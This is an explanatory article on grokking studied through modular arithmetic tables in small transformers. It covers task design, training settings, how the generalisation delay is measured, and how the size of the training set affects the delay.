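# Modular arithmetic as a test task for how small transformers generalise

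## Modular arithmetic tables, small transformers and delayed generalisation

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears when neural networks are trained. The network soon answers every example in its training set correctly but still fails on examples outside it. After many thousands more training steps with no apparent progress, it learns to answer the unseen examples correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in small networks learning arithmetic tables and named it in *Grokking*. Much of the later work uses the same kind of table, most often for addition modulo a prime number. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) call modular addition the fruit fly of grokking in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, because the networks that learn it are small enough to analyse in detail.

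### The table and the task

To add modulo 7, add in the ordinary way and keep the remainder after dividing by 7. So 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves 2. The number 7 here is the modulus, and p stands for the modulus in general. There are p possible remainders (or residues), running from 0 to p − 1, and so p × p ordered pairs to add and p possible answers. For p = 7 the whole table has 49 cells:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
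|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Now hide some of the cells. The learning task is to fill them in from the cells that remain. A person who reads digits does this at once, but the network gets no digits. It receives each residue as a separate symbol, with nothing to mark 5 as the neighbour of 6 or as larger than 2. The puzzle it faces looks more like the next table, which is the same addition table with letters in place of numbers, the rows and columns in alphabetical order, and 23 of the 49 cells blank:

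| ∘ | A | D | H | K | M | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | H | | R | A | | M | |
| **D** | T | R | | | H | | M |
| **H** | | K | M | | T | D | |
| **K** | A | | H | K | | | T |
| **M** | | H | | M | | K | R |
| **R** | M | | | R | K | | |
| **T** | | M | A | | | H | |

The exercise is still solvable. K leaves A, H and T unchanged, so it probably represents zero, and if so, we can fill in the rest of its row and column. Power and colleagues compare the exercise to a Sudoku. The tables in actual experiments are larger. The two most common moduli are 97, which gives 9,409 cells, and 113, which gives 12,769.

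### Why multiplication is addition under other names

Multiplication modulo 7 looks like a different problem. For the nonzero residues it is the same one, and the number 3 shows why. Its successive powers modulo 7 run through every nonzero residue before they repeat:

| Exponent k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3^k modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The next power, 3^6, is 1 again, so exponents wrap round at 6. Multiplying two residues therefore means adding their exponents modulo 6. For example, 4 × 5 is 20, which is 6 modulo 7. Modulo 7, 4 is 3^4 and 5 is 3^5. The exponents add to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3^3 is 6 modulo 7. Relabelling each residue by its exponent turns the 6 × 6 multiplication table into the addition table modulo 6.

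A number whose powers cover all the nonzero residues in this way is called a primitive root, and every prime p has at least one. If g is a primitive root, every nonzero residue is g^k for exactly one k between 0 and p − 2, and g^i × g^j = g^(i+j), with the exponents added modulo p − 1. So multiplying nonzero residues modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed. Power and colleagues point out that the two tasks are indistinguishable to the network, since it starts with no information about what the symbols mean. The same renaming turns division modulo p into subtraction modulo p − 1.

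Results on addition and multiplication are still not always interchangeable, for two reasons. First, multiplication modulo 97 matches addition modulo 96, but experiments on addition usually use a different table. Second, zero is not a power of anything in the list, so experimenters must decide whether to include it. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, omit it from their multiplication table, leaving 9,216 pairs. The multiplication task in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) includes it, along with a row and a column in which every answer is zero.

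### The network

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Transformers that learn modular tables are very small. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a particularly simple one for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

1. The input is a row of three tokens: a, b and "=". A token is one entry in a fixed list of symbols, here the 113 residues plus the equals sign.
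2. The network looks up a list of 128 numbers for each token, its embedding, and adds a second list that depends on the token's position. Both lists start out random, and training adjusts them.
3. An attention step moves information between positions. At the "=" position the network takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from the tokens. It works out the weights from the embeddings themselves, so they can differ from one pair of operands to the next. Four such "heads" run side by side, each with its own learned matrices.
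4. A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector at "=" by a matrix to get 512 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 128.
5. A last matrix turns the vector at "=" into 113 scores, one for each possible answer. The highest score is the network's answer.

The attention step and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the existing vector. None of the five steps has modular arithmetic built in, so the embeddings and matrices can acquire information about the order of the residues, or about wrapping round, only through training. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed, this information took the form of sines and cosines that turn addition into rotation round a circle.

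Set-ups vary around this pattern. Power and colleagues included a token for the operation and used two layers of attention and feed-forward steps, with about 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), excluding the embeddings. Manir and Rupa's transformer has no equals sign and averages the vectors at the two operand positions. In *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026), the output layer reads all three positions joined end to end, so it can combine the operands even if attention does not. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* uses a one-layer transformer with about 220,000 parameters for modulus 97. The training set can hold at most 9,409 pairs, so the model has ample capacity to memorise each answer separately.

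### Splitting the table and training on part of it

Before training, the experimenter usually divides the operand pairs at random. The training fraction is the share that goes into the training set. The remaining pairs form the held-out set, also called the validation set or test set. Nanda and colleagues, like the later *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), trained on 30% of the table for modulus 113, about 3,830 pairs, and held out the other 8,939 or so. Because the table is finite, they could test on every held-out pair, so the held-out accuracy for that run has no sampling error.

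The baseline for that count is chance accuracy, 1/p. In an addition table every answer occurs equally often, so a network that always gives the same answer is right on one pair in p, or about 1.0% of pairs for modulus 97 and 0.9% for modulus 113. In a multiplication table that includes zero, zero occurs more often than any other answer. For modulus 97, it fills 193 of the 9,409 cells, so always answering zero scores about 2%.

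Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The loss varies smoothly with the network's adjustable numbers, usually called weights, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer flips between wrong and right. The standard loss is cross-entropy. To compute it, we convert the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, and the training loss is the average over pairs. Spreading probability evenly over 97 answers gives a loss of about 4.57 per pair. Putting 99% on the right answer gives 0.01, and putting only 0.1% on it gives 6.9. The loss can approach zero but never reach it, so changing the weights can still reduce it after the network gets every training answer right. This is one reason the network's behaviour can change after it has fitted the training set.

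At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far they move. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) defines full-batch training as using the entire training set at every step, so one step is also one epoch, or one pass through the data. With smaller batches, an epoch takes more than one step. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses half of the table for modulus 97 as its training set, with batches of 512 pairs, so an epoch takes roughly nine steps. A delay of 10,000 epochs in one paper may therefore be several times as much training as a delay of 10,000 steps in another.

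Most of these experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the rule, for the simplest kind of training, as

new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight − α × gradient

where α is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight keeps its size only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up, and one that does nothing to lower the training loss fades away. Their method AdamW combines this with Adam, an older optimiser (a procedure for updating weights) that scales each weight's step by running averages of its past gradients. If one simply adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, Adam rescales the penalty along with everything else, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW applies the shrinking separately, at the same rate for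 all of them.

The effect of a reported weight decay value depends on whether the decay is first multiplied by the learning rate. The software library PyTorch does this, as an article on ICLR Blogposts explains, but the formula above does not. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, which would erase every weight at every step under that formula. With their learning rate of 0.001, PyTorch's convention instead multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step. A weight that receives no gradient would then lose half its size in about 690 steps, which is fast compared with runs of 40,000 steps.

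The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. These normally include the initial weights and, where batches are smaller than the training set, which pairs go into each batch. Whether they include the split depends on the paper. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* also uses the seed to choose which half of the table is held out, whereas Manir and Rupa use one split for all their experiments. Running five seeds therefore covers five different splits in the first paper but only one in the second.

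### Measuring the delay

Manir and Rupa define the memorisation time as the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and the generalisation time as the first step at which held-out accuracy does. The grokking delay is the generalisation time minus the memorisation time.

One of their runs shows the delay clearly, although it used a multilayer perceptron (a stack of feed-forward layers with no attention) instead of a transformer. The network adds the embeddings of a and b and passes the sum through two layers of 256 units. They trained it on 20% of the addition table for modulus 97, or 1,882 pairs, using full batches and gradient descent with momentum instead of AdamW. It fitted the training set at step 1,000, but held-out accuracy did not cross 99% until step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. The full run of 400,000 steps took about ten minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. Their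 one-layer transformer, trained on the same share of the table, showed the same pattern in all five runs, with delays between 30,000 and 76,000 steps.

During the long wait, held-out accuracy in the example run stood at about 19.9%, well above the chance level of about 1%, although Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. This is probably because the perceptron adds the two embeddings, which makes (3, 5) and (5, 3) the same input. With a fifth of the table in the training set, about a fifth of the held-out pairs have their mirror image there, and the network could get those right by memory alone. The plateau is therefore compatible with pure memorisation, and an accuracy well above 1/p does not by itself show that a network has begun to learn the rule.

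The 99% thresholds are a convention, and other papers choose differently. *Directions That Don't Drift* uses thresholds of 99% on the training set and 95% on the held-out set, and checks accuracy every 100 epochs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures its delays from 99% training accuracy to 98% held-out accuracy. These thresholds mark when accuracy first reaches a given level, but it can fall again afterwards. In *Directions That Don't Drift*, training accuracy collapsed repeatedly in every version of the experiment.

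One could also compare the two times by their ratio instead of their difference. For the example run the ratio is 33. Elsewhere in their paper, however, Manir and Rupa list what appears to be the same run with times of 2,000 and 34,000 steps. Every time in that list is a multiple of 2,000, so they probably recorded accuracy less often. The difference is 32,000 steps either way, but the ratio drops from 33 to 17. When memorisation is quick, as it usually is, a small change in its recorded time can change the ratio a lot.

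Some runs have no delay, and some never generalise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* scores 17,360 runs on modular division, of which 13,407 had a positive delay, 3,583 had none and 370 remained unresolved. Manir and Rupa exclude runs that fail to generalise within the step budget from their averages and report the number of failures separately, so their mean delay covers only runs that generalised within that budget.

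## How the task was introduced and why researchers adopted it

Power and colleagues found the delay by accident. Two of them, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI, wanted to know how many example sums a language model needs to see before it can add any two numbers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). Their models memorised the examples and failed on new sums until the pair left some runs going for days instead of hours. Alethea Power later told a conference that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports. Power and colleagues presented a first version at a workshop on mathematical reasoning in 2021 and released the longer paper in January 2022. The name "grokking" comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who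 coined "grok" to mean understanding something completely.

### The 2022 experiments

The paper covers twelve operation tables. Nine combine residues modulo 97 by addition, subtraction, division and various polynomials such as x² + y². The other three combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so each of these tables has 14,400 cells. The permutations form a group called S5 under the operation of doing one after another.

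Power and colleagues turned each cell into an equation of five tokens: the first operand, the operation, the second operand, an equals sign and the answer. Their two-layer transformer had four attention heads per layer and a width of 128 (the length of each embedding). They calculated loss and accuracy only on its prediction of the answer, and they split the equations at random for every run.

The researchers usually trained with AdamW for 100,000 steps, using a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each batch held 512 equations, or half the training set if that was smaller. They ran most experiments with three seeds, but used seven to measure how training time depends on the size of the training set. They tuned these settings on only two of the tables, modular addition and composition in S5, so the settings may suit the others less well.

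Their best-known run departs from this recipe. For division modulo 97, they trained on half of the 9,312 valid pairs, which exclude those with a zero divisor. They used plain Adam without weight decay for a million steps. They explain that they chose these settings to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Held-out accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000, and it approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues say that held-out accuracy started to rise after 1,000 times as many steps as the network needed to fit the training set, which is correct only if fitting took about 100 steps. If fitting took closer to 1,000 steps, held-out accuracy started to rise after about 100 times as many steps and approached 100% after about 1,000 times as many. An epoch here is about nine steps, so the network had gone through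 its training set roughly 11,000 times before it made visible progress on the held-out pairs.

The held-out loss helps explain why nobody had come across this earlier. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so while accuracy stayed flat, the network was putting less and less probability on the correct answers to held-out pairs. Engineers normally stop training when the held-out loss rises, and anyone who did so here would have ended the run in its first few hundred steps.

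Researchers already knew of cases where held-out loss falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Power and colleagues thought grokking might be a different phenomenon, because the second fall came so long after the training loss had become tiny and because accuracy never fell in between. According to MIT Technology Review, Lauro Langosco and colleagues argued in 2023 that grokking and double descent are aspects of the same phenomenon.

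The division run is also an extreme case. Long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the step budget. With more data, held-out accuracy rose sooner after training accuracy.

### Why earlier algorithmic benchmarks did not show the delay

Researchers had been training networks on tasks with exact rules for years before 2022. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes a network with an external memory that learned to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors. The network also learned to sort, taking 20 random vectors, each with a priority, and returning the 16 with the highest priority in order. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) describes a network that learned to add and multiply long binary numbers.

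In these experiments the supply of training examples was practically unlimited. There are 2^160 sequences of 20 eight-bit vectors, or about 10^48, so a program that generates them at random will almost never produce the same one twice. A network trained this way has nothing to memorise. Each training example is new to it, so *Neural Turing Machines* uses the training error to measure how well the network handles unseen vectors. The training and held-out curves therefore coincide, and there can be no grokking delay between them.

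These researchers were interested in whether a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on. After training on sequences of up to 20 vectors, the memory network copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes and made a few more at 120. The Neural GPU got every test example right on 2,000-bit numbers, far longer than any it had trained on. This is good evidence that a network has learned a procedure, but we can learn little from it about how much data the network needed or what happened after it had fitted that data.

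Power and colleagues note some partial exceptions. Work on bAbI, a set of generated reasoning questions, limited the training data, but most of it reported a single score for each architecture or training method. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) introduced generated questions on many kinds of mathematics, with separate tests for familiar and harder versions. Power and colleagues considered most of those tasks too involved for their purpose because a network would need an extremely large number of examples to master them.

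### What the tables offer an experimenter

A modular table is small enough to test completely, whereas random tests of a larger task can miss errors. Price (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, examined a network that multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly. It answered 2 × 2 correctly but could fail when both 2s were padded with a long row of zeros. There are about 10^200 pairs of 100-digit numbers, so a random sample will practically never include one so regular. In a table of 9,409 cells, every such failure can be found. The example run of Manir and Rupa ended at 99.35% held-out accuracy, which means about 49 wrong answers among 7,527 pairs, and anyone who repeats the run can list them.

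The labels are also exactly right, so every error comes from the network, and experimenters can add wrong labels in known amounts. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. All the networks still reached 100% training accuracy, wrong answers included, and took about as long as before. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation, but larger numbers hindered it badly. They concluded that the networks had far more capacity than they needed to memorise the training set, so a shortage of capacity cannot explain why they generalise. Quanta Magazine describes a different result that a University of Maryland team later obtained with a simpler network. Once that network had grokked, it gave correct answers even to the training pairs whose labels were wrong. Whether a network keeps its memorised errors therefore seems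 to depend on the network and how it is trained. With photographs or text, researchers would have to establish which labels were wrong before they could study this.

Power and colleagues recommended the tables partly because others could repeat the experiments quickly on a single graphics processor (GPU). All the experiments in a later study by Manir and Rupa took 10 to 12 hours of GPU time in total. Quick runs matter because delays in generalisation vary so much between seeds that a single run is weak evidence. Pearce and colleagues say that one can easily train thousands of these models. The one they examine, for addition modulo 67, has 24 neurons and 3,216 weights, few enough to display in one picture. They chose 67 because it is large enough to make the task non-trivial and small enough to keep the pictures readable.

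Researchers can control the amount of data with a single number, the training fraction. More photographs usually bring new objects and new lighting, but another cell from an addition table is one more instance of the same rule. Raising the training fraction does, however, shrink the held-out set and make it more likely that a held-out pair appears in the training set with its two numbers swapped. The network in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) also has an easily adjusted size. It is a two-layer perceptron with 3Np weights, where N is the number of hidden units and p is the modulus, so increasing N at a fixed training fraction takes it from having too few weights for the data to having more than enough.

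Finally, the mathematics of the tables is old and well understood. The residues under addition form a group, a set with an operation that is associative, has a neutral element and can always be undone. Algebra describes the structure of such groups completely, which gives researchers a list of patterns to look for inside a trained network. Power and colleagues immediately found some of these patterns. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition, the residues lay along a loop, with each residue next to the one eight higher. In a network trained on S5, the permutations fell into clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides the larger group containing it. This subgroup has ten members, so it divides the 120 permutations into 12 blocks.

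Later researchers went well beyond suggestive plots like this one. Nanda and colleagues worked out the full rotation algorithm from the weights, and Gromov wrote down a formula for weights that solve modular addition, which can be compared with the trained weights. Yet even with the mathematics known, a team at MIT that trained many networks on modular arithmetic could recognise the algorithm in only about 40% of them, according to Quanta Magazine.

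Besides these practical advantages, Power and colleagues found that the separation between fitting and generalising was much more pronounced on the tables than on natural data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute this to representation learning, because the network has to learn a useful encoding of the symbols before it can generalise. A large effect is easier to study, but its size is also a reason to doubt that the tables are typical.

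### The set-ups that became conventional

Researchers who adopted the task mostly used settings close to a few combinations of modulus and training fraction. The table lists the original setup, the division run, and two later transformer experiments on addition.

| Source | Task | Training set | Layers, width | Optimiser, batch | Weight decay | Step budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, usual recipe | Twelve tables, modulus 97 or S5 | Varied | 2, 128 | AdamW, up to 512 pairs | 1 | 100,000 |
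| Power and colleagues, division run | Division, modulus 97 | 50%, 4,656 pairs | 2, 128 | Adam, up to 512 pairs | None | 1,000,000 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition, modulus 113 | 30%, about 3,830 pairs | 1, 128 | AdamW, full batch | 1 | 40,000 |
| Manir and Rupa (2026) | Addition, modulus 97 | 20%, 1,882 pairs | 1, 512 | AdamW, full batch | 1 | 600,000 |

Comparing the delays in such a table requires accounting for how many pairs each step processes. The division run needed about a million steps of 512 pairs to generalise, while the networks of Nanda and colleagues needed about 10,000 steps of about 3,830 pairs. The division run therefore took about 100 times as many steps but processed only about 13 times as many pairs, roughly 512 million against 38 million. The two experiments also differ in operation, modulus, training fraction, depth and weight decay, so the remaining difference cannot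 be attributed to any one cause.

The step budget affects which runs count as successes. Manir and Rupa's five transformers generalised between steps 32,000 and 80,000. Under the 40,000-step budget in the row above, three of them would have counted as failures.

Two experiments with the same modulus can use different datasets. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses modulus 113 but keeps only pairs in which a is larger than b. This leaves 6,328 of the 12,769 pairs, with no doubles such as 5 + 5 and no pair in both orders. A network trained on 30% of that set sees about half as many pairs as one trained on 30% of the full table, and it is never tested on the reverse of a pair it saw in training.

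Differences in settings can also produce a false result within a single project. Manir and Rupa first estimated that transformers take 2.18 times as long to grok as multilayer perceptrons. They then found that they had given the transformer a poor weight decay and learning rate, and with better ones the ratio fell to 1.11. When they chose the best weight decay for each network separately, the ratio rose to 1.90. They attributed this rise to the transformer's earlier weight decay, but the transformer's mean delay was 50,800 steps in both of the last two comparisons. The rise came entirely from the perceptron's mean delay, which fell from 45,600 to 26,800 steps. All three ratios are for the same task and modulus.

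Researchers still use the conventional settings. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* uses modulus 97 by default, with transformers of width 128, and includes moduli 53, 67, 89 and 113 for comparison. Keeping to these conventions makes new results easy to compare with older ones, provided that the other settings also match.

### What the choice costs

The first drawback is that the set of possible inputs is fixed. When a network trains on 20% of the table for modulus 97, each residue appears as the first operand in about 19 training pairs on average, so a held-out pair is nearly always a new combination of familiar symbols. The network cannot receive a larger number or a longer sum because it has no symbols for them. Perfect held-out accuracy therefore means that the network has completed the table, and the task cannot test the kind of extension that the older benchmarks measured.

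The tables are also far more regular than most data. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, and each row is the previous row shifted by one cell. The compact trigonometric solution depends on this regularity. Gromov points out that for modulus p there are p^(p²) possible tables, nearly all of them random fillings that no network could complete from a part. Addition and multiplication are favourable cases even among tables with a simple rule. Neither Gromov nor Power and colleagues could get a network to generalise on x³ + xy² + y, even with more than 90% of the table for training.

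A third difference from ordinary data is the absence of noise, which helps the experimenter. Ordinary data mixes rules with exceptions and mistakes. The experiments with wrong labels reduce this difference a little, but randomly swapped answers are not much like the exceptions in English spelling, for example.

Mikhail Belkin, who studies neural network theory, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" among the tasks networks now perform. Researchers who use the task accept much of this criticism. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on one task. They present the work as a proof of concept.

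Researchers adopted modular arithmetic mostly because it is tractable. Power and colleagues wanted a smaller, more manageable setting than natural datasets for studying generalisation, and they concentrated on phenomena they believed would not depend on the architecture. Gromov values the task because it is simple enough to solve on paper but still requires the network to learn its own features. Pearce and colleagues propose using very simple models to explain the obscure parts of somewhat larger ones, then repeating the process with progressively larger models.

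Modular arithmetic tables are useful for testing explanations of delayed generalisation, or grokking, because researchers can check every answer and inspect every weight, and a general theory ought to work there. This gives less reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, which needs evidence from other data. Liu and colleagues provided some early evidence by inducing grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules. They also found settings that eliminate it on algorithmic datasets, so the delay is not a property of the tables alone.

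## How the size of the training set affects generalisation

The training fraction is one of the settings that can remove the delay between memorisation and generalisation. A network that trains on a small share of the table memorises those examples but does not generalise within the step budget. With a larger share it groks, and with a still larger share it generalises almost at once.

### Three outcomes at modulus 113

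Nanda and colleagues found all three outcomes when they varied the training fraction for their one-layer transformer, keeping weight decay at 1:

| Training fraction | Training pairs (approximate) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 1,280–2,550 | No generalisation within 40,000 steps |
| 30–50% | 3,830–6,380 | Grokking, which came later with less data |
| 60–90% | 7,660–11,490 | Generalisation with almost no delay |

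The networks memorised at about the same rate whatever fraction of the pairs they were trained on, so the outcomes differ only on the held-out pairs. Nanda and colleagues timed the runs by recording when each loss fell below one millionth, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9999% on the right answer. This is a much stricter test than accuracy.

The networks trained on 40% to 90% of the table all learned the same kind of rotation algorithm. They used two to five key frequencies, which are the speeds of rotation a network relies on. A network can therefore learn the rule without first spending thousands of steps in a memorised state.

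The first row of the table shows only that 40,000 steps were not enough.

### Why the threshold is not a constant

Manir and Rupa found that 20% of the table at modulus 97 was enough for all five of their transformers to generalise, with a weight decay of 1 and up to 600,000 training steps. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the same table for 150,000 steps without weight decay. Held-out accuracy did not finish rising with 40% of the table (about 3,760 pairs), but it did with 45%, after a clear delay.

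Weight decay probably explains much of the difference. When Power and colleagues compared training methods on one table, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, relative to most of the alternatives. But the two sets of transformers also differ in depth, width and dropout (randomly switching off part of the network during training), so we can't attribute the whole difference to weight decay. The larger step budget does not explain it, because the slowest of Manir and Rupa's transformers generalised at step 80,000.

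The amount of training data needed to generalise also depends on the operation. Power and colleagues found that commutative operations tended to need less data than similar non-commutative ones. They suspected that this difference depends partly on the architecture, since a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of the operands.

Even within one set-up, the threshold is a range of training fractions over which success becomes more likely. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured this with a transformer of only 11,856 parameters. One task was to compute a × b + c × d modulo 10 from four digits, which gives 10,000 possible inputs. Ootani counted a run as successful if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. None of ten seeds succeeded with about 8% of the inputs in the training set, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%. Someone who saw only the runs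 at 8% could easily have concluded that the network was too small to compute the function.

Ootani's results also show that a few runs can be misleading near the threshold. On a related task, (a + b) × (c + d) modulo 10, three runs trained on 20% of the inputs all failed, but three of ten later runs succeeded. If the true success rate is 30%, three runs will all fail about a third of the time. In Ootani's training curves for a simpler task, held-out accuracy followed training accuracy closely. So these experiments are better evidence of whether a network generalises than of how long it takes.

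### How fast the time grows as the data shrink

Just above the threshold, a small reduction in training data greatly increases the time needed to generalise. Power and colleagues measured this on the composition of permutations in S5, using the median over seven seeds. When the training set contained between about 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the number of steps to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%, though the networks still reached 100% eventually. They fitted the smaller training sets no more slowly, and usually a little faster, so the extra steps came between fitting the training set and generalising.

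Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a far gentler slope in a much larger sweep of multilayer perceptrons trained on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The 384 configurations combined three widths with four values each of the training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. In Kataria's fitted formula, the number of steps to 95% held-out accuracy varies as the training fraction to the power −2.04, so doubling the training data cuts the number of steps to about a quarter.

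We can compare the two results for a cut in training data from 30% to 25%. If each percentage point removed increases the time by 40%, the cut multiplies the time by 1.4^5, or about 5.4. Kataria's formula gives (30/25)^2.04, or about 1.45.

| Drop in training fraction | 40% more steps per point | 50% more steps per point | Power of −2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 29% | 1.40 times | 1.50 times | 1.07 times |
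| 30% to 25% | 5.4 times | 7.6 times | 1.45 times |
| 30% to 20% | 29 times | 58 times | 2.3 times |

To match Power and colleagues' slope between 25% and 30%, a power law would need an exponent of about −9 to −11.

Kataria used perceptrons and did not test permutations, whereas Power and colleagues used transformers, and their figure of 40 to 50% is for permutations only. But the difference in task is probably not the main reason for the gap. Kataria's exponent was similar for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12), and Power and colleagues report a similar exponential growth in time on every task where their transformers generalised.

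I would put more weight on Kataria's choice of training fractions, which were 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%. A drop to 25% falls outside that range. With no fraction between 30% and 50%, the fit also can't capture a sharp steepening just above the threshold. It gives an average slope over a range in which most of the networks had plenty of data.

The choice of runs probably flattens the slope further. Kataria completed 356 runs, but the formula leaves out the 59 that had not generalised after 150,000 steps. If failures were more common at small training fractions, as one would expect, the fit is missing many of the slowest runs where the curve should be steepest. Kataria also fitted a second model that included the failures, but reports only that its coefficients had the same signs. The formula is also too imprecise to settle a difference of this size. When Kataria left out one training fraction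 and predicted it from the others, using a more elaborate version of the formula, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, slightly more than the predicted effect of reducing the fraction from 30% to 25%.

Nanda and colleagues' sweep allows a rough check of both formulas. Their networks generalised after about 10,000 steps when trained on 30% of the table, but those trained on 20% did not generalise within the budget of 40,000 steps. Kataria's formula gives about 23,000 steps for 20%, so those networks should have generalised. Power and colleagues' rate gives 290,000 steps or more, which is consistent with the result. However, their rate is just as unreliable for larger training sets. Going from 30% to 60% would divide the time by more than 20,000, so networks that took 10,000 steps would instead take less than one. Neither formula describes the whole curve, which is very steep near the threshold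 and much flatter above it.

### How much data it takes to fix a representation

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) gave an early explanation of the threshold. The paper mainly studies a toy network that performs ordinary, non-modular addition. The network looks up an embedding for each number, adds the two embeddings, and passes the sum to a decoder that produces the answer.

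For example, suppose the training set contains 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which both equal 2. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, it can get both right only when E0 + E2 = E1 + E1, where E0 is the embedding of 0, and so on. This puts E1 halfway between E0 and E2. In the same way, training on 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 puts E2 halfway between E1 and E3. The four embeddings are then evenly spaced along a line, so E0 + E3 = E1 + E2. If the training set also contains 1 + 2, the network will correctly answer 3 for 0 + 3 without having been trained on it.

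With too few such coincidences, some embeddings can satisfy the equations without lying on the line, and the network gets held-out sums wrong. On this account, the critical dataset size is the smallest amount of data that forces the embeddings into the right structure. For the numbers 0 to 9 there are 55 different sums. Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set becomes much more likely to force the embeddings onto a line once it contains about 40% of these sums, or 22. In the networks they trained, the time needed to form the line rose sharply as the fraction fell to about 40%.

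The theory also predicts how long the line takes to form. Liu and colleagues replaced the real training loss with a simpler one, the average squared error in equations like E0 + E2 = E1 + E1. Gradient descent on this loss shrinks each independent pattern of error in the embeddings as e^(−ht), where t is time and h is a rate that differs from pattern to pattern. Two patterns have a rate of zero whatever the data, because shifting or stretching the whole line leaves every equation satisfied. The time the line takes to form is roughly 1 divided by the smallest of the other rates. This rate tends to fall with less data, and below the threshold it is usually zero, in which case the line never forms. A power law such as Kataria's, by contrast, gives a finite time for any amount of data above zero.

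The 40% figure does not apply directly to modular tables. The toy task counts 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as a single example, while a modular table lists both. In a large table, a random training fraction of about 23% contains at least one order of 40% of the unordered pairs. Modular addition also needs the embeddings to form a circle instead of a line. Liu and colleagues saw a circle appear when a transformer generalised at modulus 53, but they calculated the threshold for the line.

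### The phase diagram

The same paper is better known for a set of phase diagrams. These are maps of training settings that show which of four outcomes each combination produces:

- **Comprehension:** the network fits the training set and generalises with little delay.
- **Grokking:** it fits the training set and generalises much later.
- **Memorisation:** it fits the training set but does not generalise within the budget.
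- **Confusion:** it does not even fit the training set.

The first three match the outcomes in Nanda and colleagues' sweep, but Liu and colleagues obtained them without changing the amount of data. For addition, they always trained on 45 of the 55 sums, far above the threshold. One diagram in the main text has the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder as its axes, and the others have a learning rate and the weight decay. Ootani describes the diagram as having an axis for training-set size, which is wrong for these diagrams.

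Memorisation resulted from a decoder that learned quickly and embeddings that learned slowly, because the decoder could fit the training answers before the embeddings had formed any structure. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced memorisation and those that produced comprehension, and Liu and colleagues considered it a symptom of badly chosen settings. In their transformer, enough dropout removed the delay and brought the time to generalise below 1,000 steps. Enough data therefore makes generalisation possible, but whether it happens early, late or not at all depends on the other settings.

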